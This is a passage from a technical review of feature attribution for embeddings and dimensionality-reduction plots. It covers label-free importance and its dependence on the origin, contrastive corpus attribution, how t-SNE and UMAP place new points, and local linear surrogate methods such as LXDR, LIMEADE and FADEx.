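The auxiliary function is the same before and after the transformation, so any attribution method will return the same scores for it. The proof covers rotations, mirror images and swapped axes. Explaining the auxiliary function fully solves the problem of A and B, and it takes no more computation than explaining one class.

### The position of the origin

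Shifting a plot sideways is not an orthogonal transformation, so the proof doesn't cover it. For example, with the embedding $f(x) = x$, the input $x = (2, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, the auxiliary function is $g_x(x') = 2x'_1 + x'_2$, and the two features score 4 and 1. Moving the whole plot by (−2, 0) puts the point at (0, 1). The auxiliary function becomes $g_x(x') = x'_2$, and the scores become 0 and 1. The first feature's share of the total score falls from four fifths to zero, although every distance in the plot stays the same.

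The cause is that label-free importance measures movement along the line from the origin to the point. A feature that moves the point at right angles to this line gets nothing, however far it moves it. Shifting the plot by $s$ gives

$$\langle f(x) + s,\; f(x') + s\rangle = \langle f(x) + s,\; f(x')\rangle + \text{constant},$$

so the direction that counts is now $f(x) + s$ instead of $f(x)$. By choosing $s$, one can make it any direction at all. If the origin is arbitrary, the user is back to choosing an axis without a label.

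t-SNE and UMAP plots are in this position, since their cost functions contain only distances. An analyst could put the origin at the average of all the points. That settles the matter for one dataset, but the average moves whenever a cluster gains or loses members, and the attributions of every other point move with it.

A weighted sum of coordinates may be easier to justify for neural representations. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify theirs by pointing out that the coordinates are usually neuron activations, and that with common activation functions an inactive neuron outputs zero. It therefore adds nothing to the sum, while a more active neuron adds more. This also supports the choice of origin, because zero then means the neuron is inactive. Training provides a related reason to keep the origin fixed. Many self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data, use a loss based on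 cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two representations as seen from the origin, so moving the origin would change the loss.

The defence doesn't hold for every network. The encoder that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ends in a linear layer with four outputs and no activation function. One could add any constant to these outputs and subtract its effect in the first layer of the decoder, and the autoencoder would rebuild the same images, so zero has no special meaning there. Their encoder for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is a ResNet. Lin and colleagues note that such networks output only non-negative values because of their activation functions, so an origin of "everything off" makes sense for that encoder.

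### Tests on digits, heartbeats and photographs

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested label-free importance on these two encoders and on a third, an autoencoder trained on 2,919 normal heartbeats from the ECG5000 dataset and tested on abnormal ones. For each input, they ranked the features, replaced the top-ranked ones with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. The baselines were a black image for the digits, the average normal heartbeat for the ECGs and a blurred copy of the photograph for CIFAR-10.

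In all three cases the representation moved sharply after the first few replacements and more slowly after that. It moved much further than when they replaced features at random. Integrated Gradients did best for every encoder. In a stricter test on the digits, they deleted the top-ranked pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Its error rose more than that of an autoencoder trained after random deletions.

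Random selection is easy to beat, particularly on the MNIST digits. Most of each image is already black, so replacing a random pixel with black usually changes nothing, and a ranking that only placed ink above background would also beat random selection. The tests do show that the scores find features the encoder uses, but they can't show that the origin was the right place to measure from, because they included no ranking measured from another point.

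In another experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four encoders for the digits. Three came from autoencoders trained to reconstruct images, remove noise from them or fill in missing pixels, and the fourth came from a classifier. The correlations between the encoders' label-free scores ranged from 0.31 (reconstruction and filling in) to 0.44 (reconstruction and classification). The researchers compare this to the agreement between two people's eye movements over the same picture, and conclude that different training tasks don't produce interchangeable representations.

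That may well be true, but some of the disagreement could also come from the encoders' different random starts, or from where the origins of their separate four-dimensional spaces happened to fall. The comparison doesn't include a correlation between repeated runs of a single task, which would have separated the effect of the task from the effect of chance.

### Measuring from a reference point or a corpus

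The problem with shifts disappears if the user measures from a point that moves with the plot. Let $r$ be the position of a reference input, and explain

$$g(x') = \langle f(x) - r,\; f(x') - r\rangle.$$

Any shift now cancels out. If the reference is also the baseline of a complete attribution method, the scores sum to the squared distance between the reference and the point.

With the reference at the position of the input (0, 0), the earlier example gives scores of 4 and 1, however the plot is shifted. With the reference at the position of (2, 0), it gives 0 and 1. These are the same two pairs of scores as before, but each now describes how the point (2, 1) differs from a chosen reference. It differs from (0, 0) mostly in its first feature, and from (2, 0) only in its second.

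Lin and colleagues go further and let the user supply groups of examples. They had two objections to label-free importance and to RELAX, a similar method that uses cosine similarity. The first was that both methods explain only why an input resembles itself, when a user may want to know why a picture resembles pictures of dogs. The second was that both credit a feature for bringing the representation closer to its original position from any direction, including directions that correspond to no realistic input.

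Their method, **contrastive corpus attribution** (COCOA), needs a corpus $C$ of examples of interest and a foil, a set of $m$ examples to contrast them with. The number to explain is

$$\gamma(x') = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(x', c) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s(x', v_k),$$

where the $v_k$ are the foil examples and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two representations. A feature gets a high score if it makes the input more like the corpus and less like the foil. Lin and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring movement along one direction, towards the average of the corpus and away from the average of the foil. In effect the user draws an axis through the embedding by giving examples of its two ends.

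Cosine similarity still depends on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but if both move by (10, 10), it becomes 0.995. Lin and colleagues chose cosine similarity because RELAX uses it, many self-supervised networks train with it, and alternatives such as a Gaussian kernel have settings that nobody knows how to tune for explanations. For a scatter plot, the plain inner product is better. If $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the average positions of the corpus and the foil, the number to explain becomes $\langle f(x'),\, \bar{c} - \bar{v}\rangle$. A shift moves both averages equally, so their difference stays the same and the output changes only by a constant, which doesn't affect attributions.

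This version determines whether A or B scores higher. If the corpus lies one unit to the right of the foil, A scores 1 and B scores 0.7. If it lies one unit away, up and to the right, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.99. Rotating the plot does not change these scores, because the two groups rotate with it.

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on two sets of photographs and a set of X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. They started from a blurred image, restored its pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and tracked the probability that a classifier gave to the corpus class. The insertion score is the average of this probability over the whole process, and higher is better. The figures below are for the X-rays and use RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image.

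| What the attribution explains | Corpus from the image's own class | Corpus from the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.704 | 0.330 |
| Similarity to the corpus minus similarity to the foil | 0.840 | 0.590 |
| Nothing (random ranking) | 0.624 | 0.406 |

The more informative result is in the last column, where explaining why a normal X-ray resembles itself does worse than a random ranking at finding the parts that make it look abnormal. COCOA also did better in nearly all the other comparisons. One exception was Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which scored 0.386 with COCOA and 0.403 with plain self-similarity when the corpus came from the image's own class. Replacing cosine similarity with the inner product, which suits scatter plots, made little difference (0.844 instead of 0.840 for the X-rays). However, all these tests used neural encoders, and none used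 a two-dimensional embedding.

COCOA brings labels back in a weak form, since somebody has to know which examples belong in the corpus. A corpus of one image could work well, and results changed little beyond 20 images. With CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space, a sentence can serve as the corpus. In a photograph of a bicycle and a car, Lin and colleagues could pick out either one by changing the caption. The scores for self-similarity, by contrast, were mostly scattered over the pictures they tried.

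One fundamental limitation they name is that the method can't explain a corpus the model has learned nothing about. In a scatter plot, such a corpus and its foil would lie on top of each other. Their averages would nearly coincide, and the direction between them would depend on which examples the user happened to include.

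## Many embeddings come without a function to query

Almost every candidate for the number to explain contains $f(x')$, the position of an altered input. A neural encoder can compute that position for any input of the right size. Standard t-SNE can't, as its signature shows next to a classifier's:

$$\text{trained classifier}\quad f:\ \mathbb{R}^D \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad x \mapsto f(x)$$

$$\text{t-SNE}\quad \mathcal{A}:\ (\mathbb{R}^D)^n \to (\mathbb{R}^2)^n, \qquad (x_1,\dots,x_n) \mapsto (y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

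A classifier also depends on a whole dataset, but only during training. Afterward, a doctor can enter one patient at a time and get a score that no other patient entered affects. t-SNE has no such second stage, because its fitting procedure produces the positions directly rather than a function for computing them.

Suppose an analyst wants to use LIME to explain one patient's position in a t-SNE plot. A copy of the patient's record with the cough removed is a new data point, and t-SNE can place it only by running again on all $n + 1$ points, which produces a new layout. *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction* (Bardos, Mollas and colleagues, 2022) points out that retraining with the extra points gives a different model from the one the analyst set out to explain. The paper restricts its own LIME-like method to techniques that can place new points without retraining.

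Refitting is also slow. At the speeds in the UMAP benchmark with 70,000 digits, explaining one point with 5,000 separate refits would take five days with UMAP and twelve weeks with t-SNE. Adding the 5,000 copies together would take only one run, but the copies would be one another's nearest neighbours and would probably form their own cluster.

### Own influence and cross-influence

Since each position depends on every row of the data, a feature can affect a point in two ways:

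$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{own influence}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\quad (j \neq i)}_{\text{cross-influence}}$$

Own influence is the effect of a point's features on its own position. Cross-influence is the effect of other points' features on that position.

The clinic's patient $(1,1,1)$ has neighbour probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the other three patients. If the nearest, $(1,1,0)$, starts to sneeze a little and becomes $(1,1,0.5)$, the probabilities change to 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05, assuming the width of the bell curve stays the same. This changes the forces on the first patient's point, although nothing about her has changed.

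Cross-influence is not a small correction. t-SNE uses only the distances between data points, so raising everyone's fever by the same amount leaves the layout as it was. The effects of a feature on one position must therefore cancel when added up over all the points:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = -\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

Slightly raising one patient's fever moves her point exactly as lowering everyone else's by the same amount would, so even the influence of her own fever on her point reflects how she differs from the other patients.

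Zabel and colleagues calculate both kinds of influence from the full Jacobian of a t-SNE layout, whereas an earlier gradient method held all the other points fixed. One of their datasets records the activity of 396 genes in a bacterium at eight time points. With eight samples, only one eighth of the derivatives measure a sample's influence on its own position. The whole layout was highly sensitive to the third sample, taken just before the bacterium switched its metabolism. An analysis limited to each sample's influence on its own position would have missed the third sample's effect on the other seven.

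### Ways to place an altered point

The most faithful option is to **refit**, starting from the old layout so that the plot doesn't rotate or rearrange itself. This assumes that one extra point hardly disturbs the rest. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, tested the assumption by adding a point to several datasets, running t-SNE again and measuring

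$$\epsilon_n = \frac{\lVert Y - \tilde{Y}\rVert_F}{\lVert Y\rVert_F},$$

where $Y$ and $\tilde{Y}$ hold the original points' positions before and after, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two overlapping simulated clusters the average over 20 trials fell from 0.068 with 1,000 points to 0.034 with 5,000. For features of CIFAR-10 photographs it was about 0.04 at every size.

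These disturbances are small enough for someone reading the plot to ignore, but they may be too large for attribution. Changing one gene among thousands could easily move a point by less than 4 per cent of the layout's size, in which case refitting would move the point more than the change in the gene does.

A cheaper option is to **freeze the existing points** and optimise only the new one. Poličar, Stražar and Zupan (2024), in *openTSNE*, describe a software library that does this for t-SNE. In effect it defines

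$$f(x') = \arg\min_{y}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x')\,\log\frac{p_i(x')}{q_i(y)},$$

where $p_i(x')$ is the probability that $x'$ would pick data point $i$ as its neighbour, and $q_i(y)$ is the matching probability in the plot. This is a function of one input, as LIME and SHAP require, and cross-influence has disappeared from it because nothing else can move.

In an ordinary layout, attraction and repulsion balance. Poličar and colleagues note that when the existing points are frozen, a new point may never reach this balance because its neighbours can't move. They compensate by multiplying the attraction by 1.5. Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction*, warn that such adaptations may change the original objective and lower the quality of the embedding.

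In attribution, an altered copy of a point usually has the original as its nearest neighbour. If the original stays in the layout, it pulls the copy towards the old position and makes every feature look less important. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their diagnostic scores by replacing the original with the altered version. They do so for convenience and consider the difference between keeping and replacing the original negligible, but it may not be for a barely altered copy.

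**UMAP's transform** function also keeps the existing layout fixed. Islam and Fleischer (2026) give what they believe is its first written description in *On Out-of-sample Embedding in UMAP*. The function finds the new point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original data, weights them as UMAP normally does, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then repeatedly moves the new point towards one sampled neighbour and away from randomly chosen points (five by default). Because of this random sampling, two queries with the same input can return different positions.

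According to the UMAP documentation, passing the whole training set back to the function returns the stored layout. An analyst who compares a point's stored position with the queried position of an altered copy is therefore comparing the results of two procedures. It would be safer to query the unaltered point as well and measure the shift from its queried position.

The last option is to train **a neural network** that computes positions from features. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner, 2020) keeps UMAP's graph but optimises the weights of a network instead of the positions of the points. This gives a true function that is fast and differentiable, but the embedding differs from the non-parametric one. Huang and colleagues compared parametric and non-parametric versions of four methods and found that the networks preserved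 the overall arrangement but lost local detail, and often blurred the boundaries between clusters of digits. Using more than three hidden layers helped little. Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to weak repulsion between points that aren't neighbours.

All the options except refitting also assume that new points resemble the old ones. The UMAP documentation states this assumption for its transform function, and another UMAP tutorial shows what can happen when it fails. The tutorial trains a model on digits without the 2s, then uses the model to place the 2s, and many land on top of clusters of other digits. LIME and SHAP create unfamiliar inputs by design, such as the clinic's patient with a cough and no fever.

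### New points at the edges of clusters

Islam and Fleischer found that UMAP's transform function often puts new points at the edge of the right cluster instead of among their neighbours, which they call the repulsion effect. The function pushes each new point away from randomly chosen points. Deep inside a cluster, these points lie on all sides and their pushes roughly cancel, but near the boundary most of them lie on the same side, and their combined push can drive the new point out of the cluster.

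To measure the effect, they drew the convex hull of a cluster, shrank it by 5 per cent towards its centre and counted the test points outside it. They compared these counts with those from a layout of the training and test data together. The table gives their results for the cluster of handwritten 1s and for a set of 2,000 chest X-rays. The error columns show how often a test image's nearest neighbour in the plot had the wrong label.

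| How the test images got their positions | 1s near the edge | Error, all digits | X-rays near the edge | Error, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint layout with the training data | 49 | 6.14% | 76 | 23.90% |
| Transform, 5 repulsions per attraction | 104 | 7.41% | 245 | 23.85% |
| Transform, 3 repulsions | 75 | 7.41% | 79 | 25.05% |
| Transform, 1 repulsion | 48 | 7.13% | 30 | 22.89% |
| Network trained with UMAP's own loss | 51 | 8.20% | 78 | 22.30% |
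| Network trained to copy a UMAP layout | 53 | 10.24% | 63 | 23.30% |

With the default setting, more than three times as many X-rays ended up near the edge as in the joint layout, yet the error rate hardly changed. So how much the attribution is distorted depends on which quantity it explains. Attributions for cluster membership should remain fairly reliable, but those for the length of a displacement would not, because part of that length comes from the repulsion. LIME or SHAP would divide that part among the features as if they had caused it.

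Using fewer repulsions puts fewer points at the edge, but the best setting varies by dataset. One repulsion matched the joint layout for the digits but left too few points at the edge for the X-rays. Islam and Fleischer note that users rarely know where a new point should go, so tuning by hand is futile.

They favour networks, which largely removed the effect and took 0.5 milliseconds per point instead of 490 when placing points one at a time. Their network trained with UMAP's own loss also scored higher than ordinary UMAP at keeping neighbours together, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. However, the two studies used different networks and measures, and the digit errors in the table are partly consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings. Both networks in the table did worse than the default transform on the digits, and the one trained to copy a layout did worst.

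### Why positions can jump

Even with a perfect procedure for placing one point at a time, a small change in the features can send the point to a different part of the plot, a problem most classifiers don't have.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 points from two overlapping clusters. They froze a t-SNE layout and moved an extra point in a straight line between the cluster centres, $x(t) = t\,c_1 + (1-t)\,c_2$. At each step they mapped the loss for every position the point could take in the plot. Near the halfway mark, the loss had two widely separated minima, one for each cluster. Between $t = 0.47$ and $t = 0.48$, the lower minimum switched from one cluster to the other, and the point jumped across the gap.

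They also derived the force on such a point for two equally large clusters that are far apart in the plot, with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$:

$$-\nabla_y L \;\approx\; \frac{y_{\parallel} - y_{\perp} + \varepsilon\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

Here $y_{\parallel}$ is the part of the point's position along the line between the clusters, $y_{\perp}$ is the part at right angles to that line, and $\varepsilon$ is how much more the input resembles the first cluster than the second. The term $-y_{\perp}$ pulls the point onto the line, and $+y_{\parallel}$ pushes it along the line, away from the middle. The middle is therefore a saddle, where a point can't settle. The sign of $\varepsilon$ determines which way the point leaves, so a tiny change in the features can change which cluster it joins.

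A low perplexity causes a different kind of jump. It gives the loss many shallow minima, so a point that moves steadily through the original data moves through the plot in irregular hops. Liu and colleagues found that raising the perplexity usually reduced these hops.

UMAP's neighbour graph can also cause jumps. As a feature changes, one data point drops out of the $k$ nearest and another replaces it. The two are equally far away at that moment, but they may be in different parts of the plot, so the pull shifts abruptly. With $k = 15$, one swap has a limited effect. The weights sum to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ and the nearest neighbour has a weight of 1, so the furthest can have at most 0.21, about 5 per cent of the total. Exact t-SNE avoids these jumps by using every pair of points, but fast versions also keep only the nearest neighbours.

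When there are several minima, the starting positions help determine which one the optimiser finds. Poličar and colleagues cite work by Kobak and Linderman showing that initialisation largely determines the overall arrangement of t-SNE and UMAP plots. Random starts often scatter the clusters arbitrarily, while starting from PCA usually gives a coherent arrangement. In *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2026), Islam and Fleischer made UMAP's clusters more consistent across random starts by modifying the attraction. Attributions computed from one finished layout do not capture this variation. Zabel and colleagues state that their derivatives measure the stability of a single solution, not how it varies between runs.

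### What a jump does to a slope

Suppose a plot coordinate equals $x$ when a feature $x$ is below 0.5, and $x + 10$ otherwise. At $x = 0$, the derivative is 1. A linear fit to samples spread evenly around that point also has a slope of 1 if the samples stay within 0.4 of it, but the slope is 6.6 if they extend up to 1 away and 4.5 if they extend up to 2 away.

The slope of 6.6 describes neither the gradual movement within a cluster nor the jump between clusters. The fit can still look good, and this one accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. LIME's kernel width also affected the attributions for the flu classifier, but those varied between limits that the formula explained. At the jump, the fitted slope grows without limit as the neighbourhood shrinks.

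The derivative has the opposite weakness, since it does not reflect a jump that begins half a unit away. To find points near such jumps, Liu and colleagues use a perturbation score. They shift a point's features by a fixed length in both directions along each of the data's three main axes, and record the largest distance the point moves in the plot. In one test they embedded 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 pictures of textures, some of which landed inside tight clusters of deer, trucks or cars. The score identified these textures with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.698 for a specialised detector. The exact score takes 35 seconds per point to compute, and shortcuts reduce this to about half a second.

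In other places the derivative is misleadingly large. With the other points frozen, a small change $\delta$ in a point's features moves it by approximately

$$\Delta y_i \approx -H_i^{-1} B_i\,\delta,$$

where $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss at the point's position and $B_i$ describes how the features change the force on it. If the loss is almost flat in some direction, $H_i^{-1}$ is huge, and so are the derivatives of any features that push the point that way. Liu and colleagues' singularity score, the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of $H_i$, identifies these points. It took 16 seconds for 5,000 photographs, so an analyst could easily check it before trusting a gradient. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a software package with a more direct check, which looks for neighbours in the original data that the plot has separated.

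Integrated Gradients loses completeness at a jump. In the example, moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1 changes the coordinate by 11, but the gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so the attribution is only 1. The missing 10 is the move from one cluster to the other, which is probably what the user wanted to explain. Adding more points along the path doesn't close the gap, so the user would at least see it in the usual completeness check.

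## Adapting LIME by fitting local linear models

LIME can't query a t-SNE plot for the positions of altered inputs, and its usual way of altering them doesn't suit such a plot either. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* describes how, for tabular data, LIME by default adds random noise to every feature on the scale of that feature's variation across the whole dataset. A classifier will score any altered copy, but in an embedding many of the copies would belong to other clusters or to none, so their positions would reveal little about the point being explained.

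Since 2020, several groups have kept LIME's linear model but replaced the steps that come before fitting it. *Explaining t-SNE embeddings locally by adapting LIME* (Bibal, Vu and colleagues, 2020) creates new points and places them in the existing plot. Bardos and colleagues pass neighbours through the embedding's own function, if it has one. Lambert and colleagues, Zikry and Allen (*LIMEADE*, 2025), and Meneses and colleagues use points that already have a position in the embedding.

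| Method | Neighbours | Their positions in the plot | What the regression predicts | Scores per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for t-SNE (2020) | New points between the explained point and real ones | Optimised while the old layout stays frozen | Two coordinates, after a rotation | Two |
| LXDR (2022) | Nearest real points, or LIME's altered copies | Output of the embedding's function | Each coordinate separately | One per axis |
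| Globally local BIOT (2022) | All points in one region of the plot | Already known | Two coordinates, after a rotation | Two per region |
| LIMEADE (2025) | Points in a local neighbourhood | Already known | All coordinates together | One per axis, with a shared penalty |
| FADEx (2026) | Nearest real points in the original data | Already known | Displacement from the explained point | One |

### New points between real ones

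To explain a point $x$, Bibal and colleagues find its neighbours in the original data, with the neighbourhood size that t-SNE used for the plot. They then borrow SMOTE, a technique for creating extra examples of a rare class, and put each new point on the straight line between $x$ and a neighbour $x_j$:

$$z = x + \alpha\,(x_j - x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A case halfway between two real ones is more likely to be realistic than one with noise in every feature.

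In their 2020 paper, Bibal and colleagues optimise only the positions of the new points and hold all the original ones fixed, as the openTSNE library does. They don't specify whether the new points also attract and repel one another. The running time they quote grows with the square of the combined number of old and new points, which would be consistent with such interactions. Two later papers describe this step incorrectly. Bardos and colleagues write that the 2020 paper gives no details of it, and Lambert and colleagues write that the method reruns the whole of t-SNE for each new point.

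They also discard any new point that lands far from $x$ in the plot. This is sensible for a linear fit, because jumps between clusters would produce a meaningless slope. But the remaining points can only show which features shift $x$ within its surroundings, not which features keep it out of the next cluster.

The last step combines a lasso regression with a search for the best rotation, a method the same group had developed for multidimensional scaling. Cross-validation on the new points sets the strength of the penalty. Each feature gets two weights, one for each rotated axis. The rotation is specific to the explained point, so the first axis for one point does not correspond to the first axis for another.

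The test case was a t-SNE plot of 138 countries described by 45 socio-economic indicators. Around Spain, the roughly horizontal axis depended mainly on purchasing power, healthcare and the number of women in parliament, with Iceland at one end and the United States and Japan at the other. The roughly vertical axis depended only on aid to developing countries. Around Tunisia, the vertical axis reflected women's place in higher education and the economy, with Morocco and Egypt below and Uruguay above. For Denmark and Lithuania, the method found no linear explanation. Bibal and colleagues suggest that t-SNE may have made mistakes there, or that the map may be too curved. Such failures are useful, since ordinary least squares would have returned 45 coefficients regardless.

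The explanations are plausible, but the new points contain less information than their number suggests. The plot had a perplexity of 10. If that means about ten neighbours, then every new point around Spain lies on one of ten lines, so the points vary in at most ten of the 45 independent directions. The regression has no data on the other 35 or more, so the weights there depend on the lasso penalty, which favours few non-zero weights. Cross-validation can't detect this because the held-out points lie on the same ten lines.

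In the clinic example, interpolation produces points from which no regression can separate the effects of fever and cough. All four earlier patients had either both symptoms or neither, so every point on a line from the new patient to one of them has equal amounts of fever and cough. LIME could separate the two for the flu classifier because it queried a patient with a cough and no fever, who was unrealistic but was the only source of information about what a cough does by itself.

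### One regression per axis

LXDR, the method of Bardos and colleagues, is closer to the original LIME. It collects $K$ neighbours of $x$, by default 10 per cent of the data, and passes them and $x$ through the trained dimensionality-reduction model. It then fits a separate linear regression for each output coordinate, in which neighbour $n$ has the weight

$$w = e^{-2\,d(x,\,n)},$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance in the original features. The result is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per axis. In the tests, which reduced images of digits from 64 pixels to 25 coordinates, each pixel got 25 scores.

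The weights depend on the units of measurement. In the Iris data, which record the sizes of flower parts in centimetres, a neighbour at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.14. In millimetres, the same distance would be 10 and the weight about two billionths, so the regression would in effect use only $x$.

LXDR needs an embedding method that can place new points, which excludes standard t-SNE. This requirement makes sense for the neighbours that LIME generates, which are new points. However, Bardos and colleagues found that real neighbours from the training data worked better and used them in all their reported tests. Those neighbours already have positions in the embedding, so the simplest extension to t-SNE, which Bardos and colleagues mention as future work, would have needed only to look them up. *Exploring Local Interpretability in Dimensionality Reduction* (Mylonas, Mollas and colleagues,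 2024) later added other ways of generating neighbours.

PCA is a good test because its true weights are known. The table shows the distance between these weights and those from LXDR, and from a global version that fits the whole dataset at once. Two non-linear methods, kernel PCA (which applies PCA after a non-linear transformation) and an autoencoder, have no known weights, so for them the table shows how far the fitted model's prediction for $x$ is from the actual position. All values are multiplied by 100.

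| Data | PCA weights, local | PCA weights, global | Kernel PCA position, local | Kernel PCA position, global | Autoencoder position, local | Autoencoder position, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.97 | 80.79 | 3.91 | 7.14 | 4.91 | 8.39 |
| Diabetes | 0.17 | 9.75 | 2.03 | 8.09 | 7.86 | 10.66 |
| Digits | 5.32 | 5.40 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 29.45 | 39.46 |

PCA is linear everywhere, with the same weights for every point, so the Iris result (0.97 against 80.79) can't show an advantage of fitting locally. Least squares without a penalty would recover those weights exactly from the whole dataset, as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. The larger error, 0.81 before the multiplication, is large for weights that consist of three vectors of length 1, and it must come from something other than curvature.

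The likeliest source is the penalty on large coefficients. In **ridge regression**, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, a single feature with a true slope of 1 gets the estimate

$$\hat{b} = \frac{S}{S + \alpha},$$

where $S$ is the weighted sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha = 1$, a global fit with $S = 9$ returns 0.9, and a local fit with $S = 1$ returns 0.5. Local fits have fewer and more tightly packed points, so the same penalty distorts them more. For the local version to win on PCA, it probably had a weaker penalty, and LXDR does choose its penalty separately for each point by trying several values. The test confirms that a well-tuned regression can recover a linear map. It doesn't show that locality helps.

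For the digits, Bardos and colleagues report $K = 750$ neighbours, although they had cut the dataset to 449 images. The local fit presumably used all 449, which would explain why the two PCA errors are almost equal.

The non-linear columns are better evidence for local fitting, though the regression also includes the point whose position it predicts, and gives that point the largest weight. Predicting one position is also easy, since many different sets of coefficients can produce it. On 25 synthetic datasets of 1,000 points each, local fitting made almost no difference to the position error, which averaged 3.56 with 250 neighbours, 3.52 with 500 and 3.51 with 750, compared with 3.55 for the global fit.

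A small case study is more persuasive. In a kernel PCA plot of the diabetes data, one patient lay unusually far to the right, with a first coordinate of 0.12. LXDR gave the eighth feature the largest weight on that axis, 0.21. Bardos and colleagues changed the patient's value for this feature from 0.19 to the average of 0 and placed the patient again, which is possible only when the embedding has a function that can map new points. Given that weight, the first coordinate should have fallen by $0.21 \times 0.19 = 0.04$, and it did fall, from 0.12 to 0.08.

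### Regions and shared penalties

Lambert and colleagues wanted to explain the whole plot at once, so that users wouldn't have to wait for an explanation of each point they select. Their framework groups the points by their plot coordinates with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and fits BIOT separately in each group. The user chooses the number of groups. The framework doesn't have to sample new points or place them in the plot, so the computation amounts to a few sparse regressions. An interface draws the two rotated axes in every region and fades the points that the selected model predicts badly, so users can see where an explanation stops applying.

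All points in a region share the same weights, which describe what separates one end of the region from the other. Lambert and colleagues explicitly aim to explain why two points in the same cluster lie in different parts of it.

The region boundaries are a weakness, because k-means doesn't take into account how well a linear model fits each region. An optional refinement, Clustered BIOT, moves each point to the region whose model predicts its position best, refits all the models, and repeats. This is bound to improve the fit, but the rule doesn't keep each region in one piece, so two points side by side in the plot can end up with different explanations.

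A second difficulty is that grouping points by their positions in the plot can put unrelated points together. Points that are close in a t-SNE plot may be far apart in the original data, and a linear model fitted to them will reflect the plot's distortion. Meneses and colleagues criticise Hypertrix, a method for visualising distortion, for choosing neighbours in the same way.

Zikry and Allen deal with the arbitrary orientation of the axes more elegantly. LIMEADE fits all the coordinates in one regression with a **group lasso**, which treats a feature's coefficients on all the axes as a unit. With $w_j$ for the coefficients of feature $j$ and $\pi_i$ for the weight of point $i$ in the neighbourhood, a regression of this type solves

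$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl\lVert y_i - W^\top x_i\bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j \lVert w_j\rVert_2 .$$

The group lasso penalty sums the lengths of the coefficient vectors $w_j$, which don't change when the plot is rotated, unlike the absolute values summed by the ordinary lasso. If we rotate the plot by $R$ and replace every $w_j$ with $w_jR$, the error stays the same, and so does the penalty, because $\lVert w_jR\rVert_2 = \lVert w_j\rVert_2$. The best model for the rotated plot is therefore the original model with the same rotation applied.

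The group lasso also drops a feature from all the axes or from none. This gives a biologist a single list of selected proteins or genes that doesn't depend on how the plot is rotated. Zikry and Allen applied LIMEADE to single-cell protein data and report that it selected biologically meaningful features. An analyst who wants one score per feature can use the length of $w_j$, but this discards the direction.

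### FADEx step by step

FADEx treats the surrogate as an estimate of the embedding's Jacobian $J$. Meneses and colleagues assume that the embedding is smooth near $x$, so a small change $h$ in the features moves the point by about $J h$. They then estimate $J$ from points already in the plot.

The program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ in the original data and looks up their positions. For each neighbour $x_\ell$ it computes two displacements, $x_\ell - x$ in the features and $y_\ell - y$ in the plot, and the weight

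$$w_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_\ell - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with $\sigma$ equal to the median distance to the $k$ neighbours. A neighbour at the median distance therefore has a weight of 0.61, and one twice as far away has 0.14. Unlike LXDR's weights, these don't change when someone converts all the features from centimetres to millimetres. In data with very many features, however, the nearest and furthest neighbours are often at similar distances, and then all the weights are close to 0.61.

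Next comes a ridge regression of the plot displacements on the feature displacements:

$$\hat{J} = \arg\min_J\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} w_\ell\,\bigl\lVert (y_\ell - y) - J(x_\ell - x)\bigr\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ by default. There is no intercept, so the fitted model passes exactly through the explained point. The penalty keeps the problem solvable when there are fewer neighbours than features. If the data have more than 50 features, the program first runs PCA on the neighbours, keeps 95 per cent of the variance, fits the regression to the components, and converts the result back to the original features with the chain rule.

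A singular value decomposition of $\hat{J}$ then gives the amounts of stretching $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2$ and their directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. These determine the score $\phi_j$, which for a two-dimensional plot is $\lvert v_{1j}x_j\rvert + (\lambda_2/\lambda_1)\lvert v_{2j}x_j\rvert$.

Dividing by $\lambda_1$ removes the overall scale, so the scores would stay the same if every feature moved the point twice as far. The scores can therefore rank the features of one point, but we can't use them to compare how sensitive different points are.

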